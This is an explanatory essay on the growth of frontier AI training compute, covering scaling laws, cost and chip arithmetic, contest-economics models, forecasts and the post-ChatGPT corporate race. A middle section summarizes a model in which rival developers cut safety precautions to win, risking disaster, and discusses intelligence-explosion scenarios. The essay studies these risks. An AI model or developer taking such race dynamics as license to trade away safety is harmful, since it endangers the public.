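# How competition and resource limits shape the growth of the largest AI systems

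## What it means to scale a general method

The largest AI systems are neural networks, programs whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. A few companies build them in data centers that hold tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. "Compute" is the computing power used to develop or run these systems. The compute used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute. OpenAI's GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train in 2020. xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ in 2025, well over a thousand times as many.

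Competition drives the growth of the largest AI systems because firms and states each want a better system than their rivals have. Shortages of money, chips, electricity, or memory slow that growth, as does the time needed to construct buildings. Both pressures depend on a property of the underlying method.

A general method is a way of building AI that works across many tasks and improves predictably with more compute and data. The relevant one here is the large neural network trained on broad data. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's technical paper on its own language models, describes such systems as general models for a large variety of tasks. A bigger model is usually better at translation, programming and answering questions about chemistry, so the same spending improves all of them. For most of the history of AI, spending on a system produced a solution to one task. Google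 DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero is a late and extreme example. It used so much compute, most of it on simulated games, that Epoch AI treats it as an outlier in its growth statistics, and the resulting program only played Go.

Suppose a larger system costs $1 billion and is worth $50 million to each of a hundred industries. No single industry would pay for it, but it is worth $5 billion to them together. A company also has more to fear from a competitor's larger system than from a competitor's better Go program, because the larger system may be better at everything the company sells. The computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in 2019 that "general methods that leverage computation" had won out during 70 years of AI research. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* quotes him to support forecasting progress from compute alone. That is a strong claim, and Epoch AI concedes that a run of better algorithms could break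 the link between compute and progress.

### Scaling laws

Training builds a model by having a network repeatedly predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. After each batch of predictions, the training program slightly adjusts the network's parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that measures the network's error. Inference is running the finished model, for users or for research.

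In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, studied how loss depends on size. They trained networks with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters on 22 million to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law, so each time compute rose by a given multiple, the loss fell by a fixed percentage. When compute was allocated optimally, the exponent was about 0.050, which means that ten times the compute multiplied the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, an 11% reduction. The shape of the network hardly mattered. Gains on the training text also carried over to other kinds of text, with a roughly constant increase in loss, which is early evidence that the method was general.

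Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to use a bigger compute budget was an expensive mistake. For a tenfold increase, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times more text. Developers followed this advice. DeepMind's Gopher, for example, had 280 billion parameters but was trained on just 300 billion tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models and concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, each by about 3.2 times for a tenfold budget increase. They traced much of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, a training setting that Kaplan and colleagues had held fixed, which made short runs look worse than they had to be. To test their conclusion, they used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of the size, on more than four times as much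 text. Chinchilla beat Gopher across a large range of tasks.

Hoffmann and colleagues also wrote the loss as a sum of three terms:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is a floor, the unpredictability of language itself, which no amount of compute removes. The other two terms are the price of a finite model and of finite data. Their published coefficients contained an error, because the fitting software had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again:

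L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The corrected version gives a best ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with how DeepMind had actually trained Chinchilla.

For Chinchilla's own size and data, the formula gives a loss of 1.974, of which 0.157 lies above the floor. Ten times the compute, split evenly between parameters and tokens, cuts the part above the floor by a third, to 0.104, but cuts the total loss by less than 3%. Which figure better describes progress is partly a matter of taste, because users care about what a model can do rather than its loss. The gains look larger on tests. *AI in 2030* reports that scores had recently been rising by about 14% per tenfold increase in compute on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and by 19% on a set of difficult mathematics problems. But across many different models, training compute accounts for only a bit under half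 of the variation in GPQA scores.

There is also no proof that the curve must continue. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes scaling laws as local empirical fits whose slopes differ from one setting to another. Still, the fits have been accurate enough to plan with. Before building its largest Llama 3 model, Meta trained small ones on budgets of up to 10²² operations and extrapolated to a budget 3,800 times larger. The fit indicated a size of 402 billion parameters, and Meta built the model with 405 billion. Meta used a second fit to forecast the model's score on a science exam, and the forecast was only slightly too low. A company can raise far more money if it can estimate in advance what that money will produce.

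### One training run, worked through

Operations on a computer go by the name FLOP, and a chip's speed by FLOP per second. The standard estimate for a training run comes from Kaplan and colleagues:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To predict one token, the network uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, so training takes about six per parameter for each token. This rule still holds in 2026, but many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token, so only their active parameters count. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data, applies this to Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active. Counting all 400 billion would overstate its training compute about thirtyfold.

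Llama 3.1 405B, from July 2024, is an old model by now. It makes a good example because Meta published the numbers, which leading companies seldom do any more. It has 405 billion parameters and learned from 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Meta used up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at 16-bit precision, but chips in a cluster spend much of their time waiting for data from one another, and Meta reached 38% to 43% of the maximum. At 40%, the cluster would do 6.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and finish in 5.9 million seconds, or 69 days. The run took 72 days, according to Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study of physical limits. A small gap is expected because part of the training ran on 8,192 chips and Meta logged 148 interruptions from faulty chips alone.

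Each H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 1,700 watts including its share of servers, network and cooling, so 16,000 of them need 27 megawatts. The run uses about 26 million chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume rents of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour for similar hardware, which would put the cost at roughly $40 million to $80 million.

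That price covers only the final run. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, a tenth of it on the final training of models it released. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and models it never released. The share spent on final training was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai, two smaller Chinese companies.

Producing a token in inference takes about two operations per parameter, a third of what it takes to train on one. Once users have run three times as many tokens through a model as it was trained on, inference has used as much compute as training. For Llama 3.1 405B, that point comes at about 47 trillion tokens. Companies therefore no longer follow the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio minimizes loss for a given training budget but leaves out the compute used for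 inference. A company with many users does better to train a smaller model for longer. Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, a small model listed in *UberWeb*, was trained on 36 trillion tokens, about 21,000 per parameter.

### Where the growth comes from

A developer can get more training compute from more chips, faster chips or a longer run. Epoch AI fitted a trend to each for the largest models since 2018. The number of chips grew 1.69 times a year, the length of runs 1.53 times and the speed of the chips 1.41 times. In proportional terms, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and better chips for the rest. (The three rates multiply to 3.6, somewhat below the measured total of 4.2, because not every model has data for all three.)

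The rates have since changed. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, updated in November 2026, estimates that performance per chip has grown 1.6 times a year since 2015. That figure covers chips as they are released, while the 1.41 figure covers the chips that developers trained on. Some of the improvement cannot be repeated because it came from using fewer bits in each calculation. Halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, and designers have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4.

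Lengthening training runs is closer to its limit. Epoch AI more recently estimated that the length of frontier language-model runs has grown 1.4 times a year since 2020 and will reach its useful maximum around 2027. A run uses the algorithms, and largely the hardware, available when it began. Algorithms improve about threefold a year and compute per dollar 1.35-fold, so a rival who starts later gets more from each day of training. For a run that must finish on a fixed date, the value of starting a time d before that date is proportional to d × e^(−gd), where g is the combined rate of improvement, about 1.4 a year. This peaks at d = 1/g, or 8.6 months. A company that trained for two years would get a worse model than one that waited. In practice runs may never come near the maximum, since *AI in 2030* cites reports that they have settled at around two months. Either way, further growth in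 training compute has to come from the chips, mostly from buying more of them.

### One run, one site, the whole world

Reports of "AI compute growing fivefold" and "AI compute growing two-and-a-half-fold" can both be correct, because they refer to different things. The table gives capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would match it. Its data come from several Epoch AI pages, including *AI scaling* for the latest growth rates of sites and of world capacity.

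| Measure | Size | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| Compute in one training run | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (Grok 4, the largest publicly known) | about 5 times a year since 2020 |
| Capacity at one site | 700,000 H100-equivalents at Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle campus, since overtaken by SpaceX's Colossus 2 | record doubles every 7 months, or 3.3 times a year |
| Capacity in the world | about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 | yearly additions grow about 2.5 times a year |

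The first row is a total, like the distance a car has driven, while the other two are speeds. Runs can therefore grow faster than the clusters they use by lasting longer, which explains much of the gap between the first row and the last. Multiplying the growth rates for chip numbers and chip speed shows that clusters grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, only slightly faster than world capacity.

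If runs stop getting longer, growth at the old pace requires a larger share of the world's AI chips. *AI in 2030* estimated that a single frontier run occupied about 2.5% of installed capacity. If runs of constant length kept growing 4.5-fold a year while capacity grew 2.5-fold, one run would need every AI chip in the world after about six years. The capacity that leading companies can still take over is large but finite. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five developers with the most compute together had less than half of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025.

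Training a model on text is also a shrinking part of what those chips do. Reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems many times and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers, has become a large use of compute. So has letting the finished model reason at length before it answers. Developers can to some extent trade training compute for inference compute. *AI in 2030* estimates that about ten times more training allows ten times less inference at equal quality. A company that uses 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on inference could get the same results from 10 and 10, so neither use should displace the other. Public figures on the actual split are poor. *AI in 2030* puts inference at 60% to 80% of compute, while Epoch AI elsewhere divides power demand about equally between training, experiments and inference.

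### Money, time and physics

Spending on an industry can multiply for years while it is small relative to the economy. The cost of training a frontier model has grown about 2.5 times a year, and at that rate a $40 million run becomes a $1 billion run in three and a half years, which is still a trivial sum for a large economy. But Epoch AI expected total capital expenditure on AI, mostly chips, buildings and power equipment, to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The hyperscalers, the few companies that own the largest cloud data centers, have been raising their capital expenditure by about 70% a year. At that rate, annual spending would grow from $1 trillion to the equivalent of today's entire world output in about nine years. Spending must slow to roughly the economy's growth rate long before then, unless AI makes the economy grow much faster, as some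 economists think it could. *AI in 2030* cites a model in which investing a double-digit percentage of world output is optimal, but that result depends on the assumption that a large enough training run can automate all work.

Physics also limits the size of a training run. Each training step has to pass through the network's layers in order, forward and then back, and each pass takes some minimum time. Developers can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain batch size the extra text improves the model little, so a big run needs many steps, one after another. Epoch AI's 2024 study put the resulting ceiling at 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP or more, about 6,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Adding chips does not raise this ceiling, and it makes a related problem worse because more data has to move between chips. The first Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models,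 trained on 8 chips for 12 hours, according to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*. These ceilings assume present-day equipment, and faster connections between chips would raise them.

Companies can spend money to get more chips and electricity, but new supply takes time. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes nearly all the leading AI chips, three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processors, and one Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. All of them can expand, but the supply of AI chips can grow only as fast as the slowest of them. New power stations take three to five years from the decision to build. So far, lead times like these have been the constraint. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article in Transformer, examined why the biggest training runs had stopped growing, and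 one reason it gave was that companies had run out of chips. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips that OpenAI had at the start of that year. If those 200,000 were all H100s at 40% utilization, the run would have taken nearly five months.

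## Up to 2022: theories of races and forecasts of growth

Long before anyone trained a large neural network, economists studying patents worked out why rivals overspend on a prize. In *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), Glenn Loury modeled several firms that each pay for a research program at the start. A bigger program tends to succeed sooner, though luck plays a part, and only the first firm to succeed gets the patent. Loury found that adding firms makes each one invest less but still brings the invention forward, because more of them are trying. He also found that firms invest more than is good for society, because each ignores what the others lose if it wins.

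In two papers from 1980, Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz asked how many firms would enter such a race. If the biggest spender is certain to finish first, only one firm does any research, because no other firm would spend money to finish second. That firm still has to spend almost as much as the patent is worth, because otherwise a rival would enter and outspend it. The number of active competitors is therefore a poor guide to how much pressure a developer feels.

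### The contest model

A contest is an economic model in which rivals spend resources to raise their chance of winning a prize, and losers do not get their spending back. In the standard version, which Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, a rival's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If a firm spends x, its rivals together spend Y and the prize is worth V, the firm's expected profit is

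V × x/(x + Y) − x

One more dollar raises its expected winnings by V × Y/(x + Y)², and the firm keeps adding dollars until that gain falls to one dollar. When all n rivals are alike, Y is (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes

x = V(n − 1)/n²

When two rivals compete for a prize of 100, each spends 25 and can expect a profit of 25. With five rivals, each spends 16 and can expect a profit of 4, while total spending rises from 50 to 80. As more rivals join, total spending approaches the full value of the prize.

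The two rivals would both do better by spending 1 each, since each would still win half the time and expect a profit of 49. But if one sticks to 1, the other does best by spending 9, which wins 90% of the time and brings an expected profit of 81, so an agreement to hold back needs some means of enforcement.

Spending in this model is proportional to the prize, so if a general method makes a larger system worth ten times as much, every rival spends ten times as much. Rivals spend less when they are unequally matched. If one firm's dollars are half as effective as the other's, each spends 22, and if they are a tenth as effective, each spends 8. Spending also depends on how strongly money affects the outcome. If the odds depend on the squares of the amounts spent, two equal rivals spend 50 each and use up the entire prize.

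The model assumes that there is one prize of known value, that all rivals spend once and at the same time, and that each can raise any amount of money. None of this is quite true of AI. The second-best system still earns money, so the effective prize is the gap between first place and second. If the winner gets 100 and the loser 60, the two rivals spend as if the prize were 40. But AI chips keep some of their value after a training run, which increases spending. If every rival could recover half its outlay by renting out its chips, each would buy twice as many, because each dollar spent would have a net cost of only fifty cents.

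The model doesn't include time either, so nobody can fall behind. Christopher Harris and John Vickers added it in 1985 by modeling a race as a series of steps, with each rival seeing the other's position before deciding what to spend next. Once one rival is far enough ahead, the other gives up, because catching up would cost more than the prize is worth. The leader can then slow to the pace it would choose if it were alone. In a 1987 version with luck at each step, they found that the leader tries harder than the follower, and that both try harder as the gap narrows. Whether a follower in AI gives up should therefore depend on the cost of catching up, which was very low in 2020.

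### Trading safety for speed

A developer can also get ahead by taking fewer safety precautions. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this choice in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more the outcome depends on capability rather than on how much safety each team gives up.

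In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Suppose all teams have chosen the same s and one of them lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, instead of losing to an equally careful rival, is worth s × e to it, so it gains ε × s × e/μ. The cost is an extra risk of disaster of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. Gain and cost balance at

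s = μ/(en)

or at complete safety if μ is at least en. Below that limit, doubling either the number of teams or the enmity between them halves the level of safety.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these risks of disaster when μ = 2:

| What teams know | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
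|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 20% |
| Only their own | 33% | 67% | 19% | 44% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 67% | 23% | 45% |

Knowledge of capabilities usually increases the risk, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to cut corners that an uninformed team lacks. When all capabilities are public, the leader's safety depends only on its margin over the second-place team, so two closely matched teams are dangerous even if both are strong. At low μ and low enmity (e), however, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge. Extra teams can also reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. At μ = 4 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five is seldom weak.

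Armstrong and colleagues thought the case of complete ignorance was close to the real situation in 2013, when organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. That is less true now. Scaling laws let a developer estimate what more compute will achieve, and public test scores show roughly where its rivals stand. If Armstrong and colleagues' model is right, both kinds of information make the race more dangerous.

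The percentages deserve little weight because they depend on a one-for-one exchange between safety and speed and on a single winner whose system settles everything. Teams in the model also cannot buy more capability, as AI developers later did. The effect of enmity seems more robust, since it appears in all three cases and a team that minds losing less has less reason to take risks. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggested joint projects and mergers. They also noted that although secrecy keeps teams ignorant of one another, it makes it harder for them to build trust.

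### A sudden jump or a gradual climb

Early theorists of AI races expected the winner to gain an extraordinary prize. Their premise went back to the 1960s. As Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described it, AI programs that could replace people in almost every field, including AI research, would design their own successors and greatly speed up technological progress. Many writers called this an intelligence explosion, but they disagreed about how abruptly it would begin.

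Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, argued that how suddenly AI arrives depends on whether hardware or software is ready last. Sandberg gave the reasoning in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware comes last, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its makers can afford. They will have no spare machines to run more copies, so progress can go only as fast as the supply of hardware. If software comes last, computers keep improving while researchers look for the missing idea. By the time someone finds it, there is far more hardware than one human-level AI needs, a surplus known as the "hardware overhang", and its owners can immediately run many copies or a much faster version. Sandberg concluded that AI would arrive either early and gradually or late and suddenly, and that a late but smooth arrival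 was hard to argue for.

Salamon (2011) made a similar point about software-limited AI, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the overhang to a much wider audience. The evidence at the time suggested that software was the bottleneck. Sandberg pointed out in his post that hardware capacity had grown about a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in AI. He also raised the possibility of deliberately slowing Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips, to keep the overhang small, but asked who would want to do that.

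The argument left out training, in which hardware can produce the software by setting a neural network's parameters. A better system therefore tends to need a bigger computer from the start, which uses up part of the surplus. There still seems to have been a modest overhang. Epoch AI suggests, without much confidence, that experiments between 2010 and 2018 were small compared with the available compute. Developers who saw that deep learning worked better at larger scale could quickly train bigger systems by using more of the existing chips. Beyond roughly 10²² FLOP they needed large dedicated clusters, and growth slowed. If that is right, the overhang took most of a decade to use up.

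In 2020, Ajeya Cotra of the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy wrote the most detailed treatment of the gradual alternative, a draft report. She asked when a developer could afford to train "transformative AI", AI with an impact at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's. She estimated the compute required using "biological anchors", which are comparisons with nature. The estimates ranged from about 10²⁸ FLOP, based on the computation a human brain does while a person grows up, to about 10⁴¹, based on the computation done by all the nervous systems in evolutionary history. She then projected how fast compute would get cheaper, how fast algorithms would improve and how much developers would be willing to spend.

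According to Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Cotra expected the cost of the most expensive training run to rise steeply to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years until 2040, reaching about $180 billion. After that, spending would grow more slowly until it reached a cap of 1% of the largest economy's output. The cap was based on comparisons with the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program.

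Other forecasters expected far lower spending. Hadshar reports that superforecasters (people with strong records of prediction) in a 2022 tournament gave a median forecast of $35 million for the largest training run by the end of 2024. Many had multiplied the current cost by a modest factor. They also expected spending to double only about every 8.4 years. The $35 million forecast was already too low in 2023. Cotra had also become less confident in her forecast of a $1 billion run by 2025, but it held up well. The compute for Grok 4 in 2025 would have cost about $500 million to $1 billion at the same prices and efficiency as for Llama 3.1 405B.

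Cotra's larger error was about algorithms. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares her assumptions with later data from Epoch AI. She was close on spending and the price of compute, but she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, and they became about 200% more efficient. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and had said that this was the part she had researched least. Her model implied that effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra compute, would grow 3.6-fold a year. It grew 10.7-fold, partly because training runs also got longer. This largely explains why her median date of 2050 for transformative AI now looks late. A developer that held its spending constant would also have fallen behind faster than she expected.

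### The first measurements

Few people had measured the growth in training compute before OpenAI's *AI and Compute* (2018). It tracked the largest training runs from AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network trained for five or six days on two gaming graphics cards with about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, to AlphaGo Zero in 2017, which used about 1.6 × 10²³. Over that period, the compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months. Before 2012 it had doubled about every two years. OpenAI attributed most of the growth to researchers who kept finding ways to use more chips in parallel and were willing to pay for them.

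OpenAI argued that this growth could continue for several more years. The hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware. Companies also owned many more chips for running models than for training them, and could switch some of them to training. An appendix listed important results that had needed little compute, including the Transformer, which used less than a ten-thousandth as much as AlphaGo Zero.

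Ryan Carey replied two months later in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018). He combined the growth in compute with the slower fall in its price and calculated that the cost of the largest run was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million. The richest companies might pay $20 billion for one experiment, about what Amazon or Google then spent on all research and development in a year. Costs would reach that level in about 3.5 to 4.5 years. If the US government paid $200 billion, or 1% of national output, which Carey thought possible, the trend could continue for five or six years. Specialized chips that made compute a thousand times cheaper would add only another three or four years. Carey's formula slightly understates how fast costs were rising, and correcting it brings the company and government limits forward by three to six months. Greg Brockman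 of OpenAI had just told a committee of the US House of Representatives that he expected the trend to continue for five years on existing technology.

AI Impacts' *Reinterpreting "AI and Compute"* disputed many readers' view that OpenAI's data meant very capable systems would come sooner. It argued that if compute had been growing faster than people thought, each unit of it had achieved less than they thought, and the growth would be harder to sustain. This was a fair objection in 2018, when nobody had yet published the scaling laws for language models.

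The trend had stopped almost as soon as OpenAI described it. According to *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (2021), a post on the Alignment Forum, the compute used in the largest run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. A run on the trend line would have needed around 100 times as much compute as GPT-3 and cost $0.2 billion to $1.5 billion. Nobody had come close to Carey's limits, so the trend did not end because the world lacked the money to continue it. Part of the explanation is that the trend line ended on an outlier, AlphaGo Zero, which made it too steep. When Epoch AI excludes AlphaGo Zero and a sister program, it finds that growth at the frontier slowed to 4.2 times a year after about 2018. At that rate compute still doubles roughly every six months, which is fast, though slower than OpenAI's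 figure.

### GPT-3 and the uneven response

OpenAI released GPT-3 in May 2020. The model had 175 billion parameters and was trained with about twice as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, on a machine that would have ranked among the world's five largest supercomputers. A commonly used estimate of the training cost is $4.6 million. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, stressed that GPT-3 had learned skills nobody had set out to teach it. It could write passable code, simple music, and news articles that readers mistook for human work. OpenAI had shown that a few million dollars spent on a general method could produce useful results in many areas at once.

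Only some well-funded rivals responded quickly to GPT-3, whereas a simple contest model would predict that all of them would. Chinese researchers built PanGu-alpha, a model of similar scale, and both Google and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence released trillion-parameter mixtures of experts. But it took 17 months for anyone to announce a substantially larger model of GPT-3's kind, the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG from Nvidia and Microsoft. DeepMind announced Gopher two months later. OpenAI did not hurry to build a bigger model either. Lohn and Musser thought that it had turned instead to adapting GPT-3 for products it could sell, such as the programming tool Codex.

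A likely reason for the delay is that companies disagreed about how much a very large language model was worth. Contest models give every rival the same known prize value, V, but in 2020 that value was a matter of opinion, and GPT-3 had not yet led to a mass-market product. Technical difficulty probably contributed too. Money cannot explain the delay, because any large technology company could have paid for several GPT-3s, and OpenAI did not have the kind of lead that makes a follower give up in Harris and Vickers's model. By the spring of 2022, Google had trained PaLM using about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eight times as much as GPT-3, so the race was under way before it drew much public attention.

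### The forecast of a slowdown

Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser wrote their brief during this lull at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank. They predicted that growth in training compute would soon slow because training was expensive, AI chips were in limited supply, and very large models caused data congestion among the many processors training them.

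They estimated the cost from the rental price of Google's own AI chips. A petaflop/s-day, which is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a full day or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, cost about $450. GPT-3 had needed some 3,600 of these, so it would have cost about $1.65 million if the chips had run constantly at full speed. On OpenAI's trend line, the largest model at the end of 2021 should have needed just over a million petaflop/s-days, at a cost of more than $450 million. By October 2022 the largest run would cost as much as the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion fusion laboratory, and by May 2023 as much as the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson. In October 2024 it would pass about $450 billion, the equivalent of the Apollo program's yearly share of national output. In June 2026 it would exceed the entire US economy. Even if compute per dollar doubled every two years, that last date would move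 only to May 2027.

This arithmetic shows that training compute could not keep doubling every 3.4 months, and it did not. On that trend, the largest model of March 2023 would have used about 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released that month, used about 2 × 10²⁵ by Epoch AI's estimate, almost 90 times less. But growth could have continued for much longer at a slower rate. If costs had started at $4.6 million in 2020 and risen 2.5-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI has since measured for frontier models, they would not have reached the size of the US economy until the late 2030s. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* estimates that the cost of large training runs grew even more slowly between 2015 and 2022, by only about 1.6-fold a year.

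Lohn and Musser expected AI to keep improving, but with progress depending more on better algorithms and on systems built for particular uses. They saw AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure program, as a possible model. They advised the US government to focus on attracting and training researchers instead of simply outspending rivals on compute. Events went against this advice, as training compute continued to grow four- to fivefold a year, mostly in general-purpose language models, and governments came to treat chips as a strategic resource. A later CSET report still described signs that growth was slowing and noted that people preferred to download medium-sized models. Both observations were reasonable, but they did not match what the leading companies did next.

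One of the brief's side calculations has proved more accurate than its main claim. Lohn and Musser estimated that training a hypothetical GPT-4 with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would take at least 450,000 petaflop/s-days, or 7,600 chips running for a year, and cost about $200 million. The real GPT-4, released 14 months after the brief, used about half that much compute.

Of the three reasons, traffic jams between chips have mattered least so far. Lohn and Musser called them arguably the main obstacle to larger models and gave Megatron-Turing NLG as an example. Each copy of that model took up 280 chips, with its layers spread across 35 servers and each layer split among eight chips. Some experts doubted that developers could go much further. Two years later, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on up to 16,000 faster chips and kept them working together fairly efficiently. Moving data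 between chips is still a problem, but engineers have pushed the limit well beyond where it seemed to be in 2022.

The supply of chips turned out to be a tighter constraint than the brief suggested. From Nvidia's sales, Lohn and Musser estimated that 35 million AI chips reached data centers every year, and calculated that if the old trend continued, by the end of 2025 a single model would need all of them for three years. They suspected that their estimate was too high because data-center chips cost far more than gaming chips, and it was in fact much too high. At 40% of their maximum speed, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025, about 20 million H100-equivalents, could do only about 1.4 times as much computation as the chips Lohn and Musser estimated were supplied in 2021 alone.

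No developer is known to have spent $13 billion, the cost of the Higgs search, on one training run, so Lohn and Musser's doubts about a run on that scale have held up. But companies buy chips and buildings for many runs and for millions of users, and their worldwide spending, heading for $1 trillion a year in 2026, is more than twice the Apollo figure. Electricity, which later became a serious constraint, was not among the three reasons, though the brief discussed GPT-3's energy use in an endnote about carbon emissions.

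Larger investments in compute also have longer lead times, meaning a longer delay between deciding to build capacity and having it in use. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives rough figures. A developer that invests less than $30 million in compute can rent chips almost immediately. Between $30 million and $1 billion, it has to buy them and wait about half a year. At $3 billion, it needs a new data center, which takes one to two years. At $10 billion to $30 billion, it needs a very large data center or a power plant, which takes two to three years. GPT-3's training run cost well under $30 million. Companies that wanted to spend much more had to order tens of thousands of chips, and from 2023 on they were all ordering at the same time.

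## 2022 to 2023: ChatGPT, rivalry between firms and the shortage of chips

OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, as a free research preview. According to a press account quoted by Willison (2023), some employees bet on how many people would use it in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. It had a million users within five days. *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (Hu, 2023) reported an estimate by the bank UBS that 100 million people used it in January, two months after its launch.

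Disagreement over what a large language model was worth had probably slowed the response to GPT-3. ChatGPT settled much of that disagreement, giving every large technology company reason to raise its estimate within the same few weeks.

### Google's alarm and Microsoft's bet

Grant and Metz reported in *The New York Times* that Google's management declared a "code red" in December 2022 because people might use chatbots instead of search engines. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, later said he had not used the phrase himself, though according to Fortune (2023) he did not deny that someone had. The threat became more concrete by April 2023, when Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the default search engine on its phones, which would have ended a contract worth $3 billion a year.

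Google had its own language models but kept its chatbots from the public, which made sense as long as no other company offered one. Suppose search earns 100, and a chatbot would earn 20 but take 30 away from search. Without a rival, the company earns 100 if it holds the chatbot back and 90 if it launches. Once a rival launches one, search loses the 30 anyway, and the company earns 70 without a chatbot or perhaps 80 with one. Google was therefore slow to launch a chatbot because of its search business, and hurried for the same reason once OpenAI had launched one. It announced Bard on February 6, 2023, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, and in April it merged its two main AI laboratories into Google DeepMind.

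Three years later, when OpenAI also had a large business to lose, Goldman (2025) reported that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had declared a "code red" of his own over Google's Gemini 3. Altman promised that OpenAI would release a new model the following week, which had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests.

On January 23, 2023, Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. It invested $10 billion, according to Quartz (2026), after $1 billion in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021. GeekWire reported in May 2026, from the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the two companies, that Microsoft was already preparing the investment in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, wrote in an email at the time, "I don't want to be IBM and OpenAI to be Microsoft." IBM had built its personal computer around Microsoft's software in the 1980s,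 and Microsoft ended up with the stronger business.

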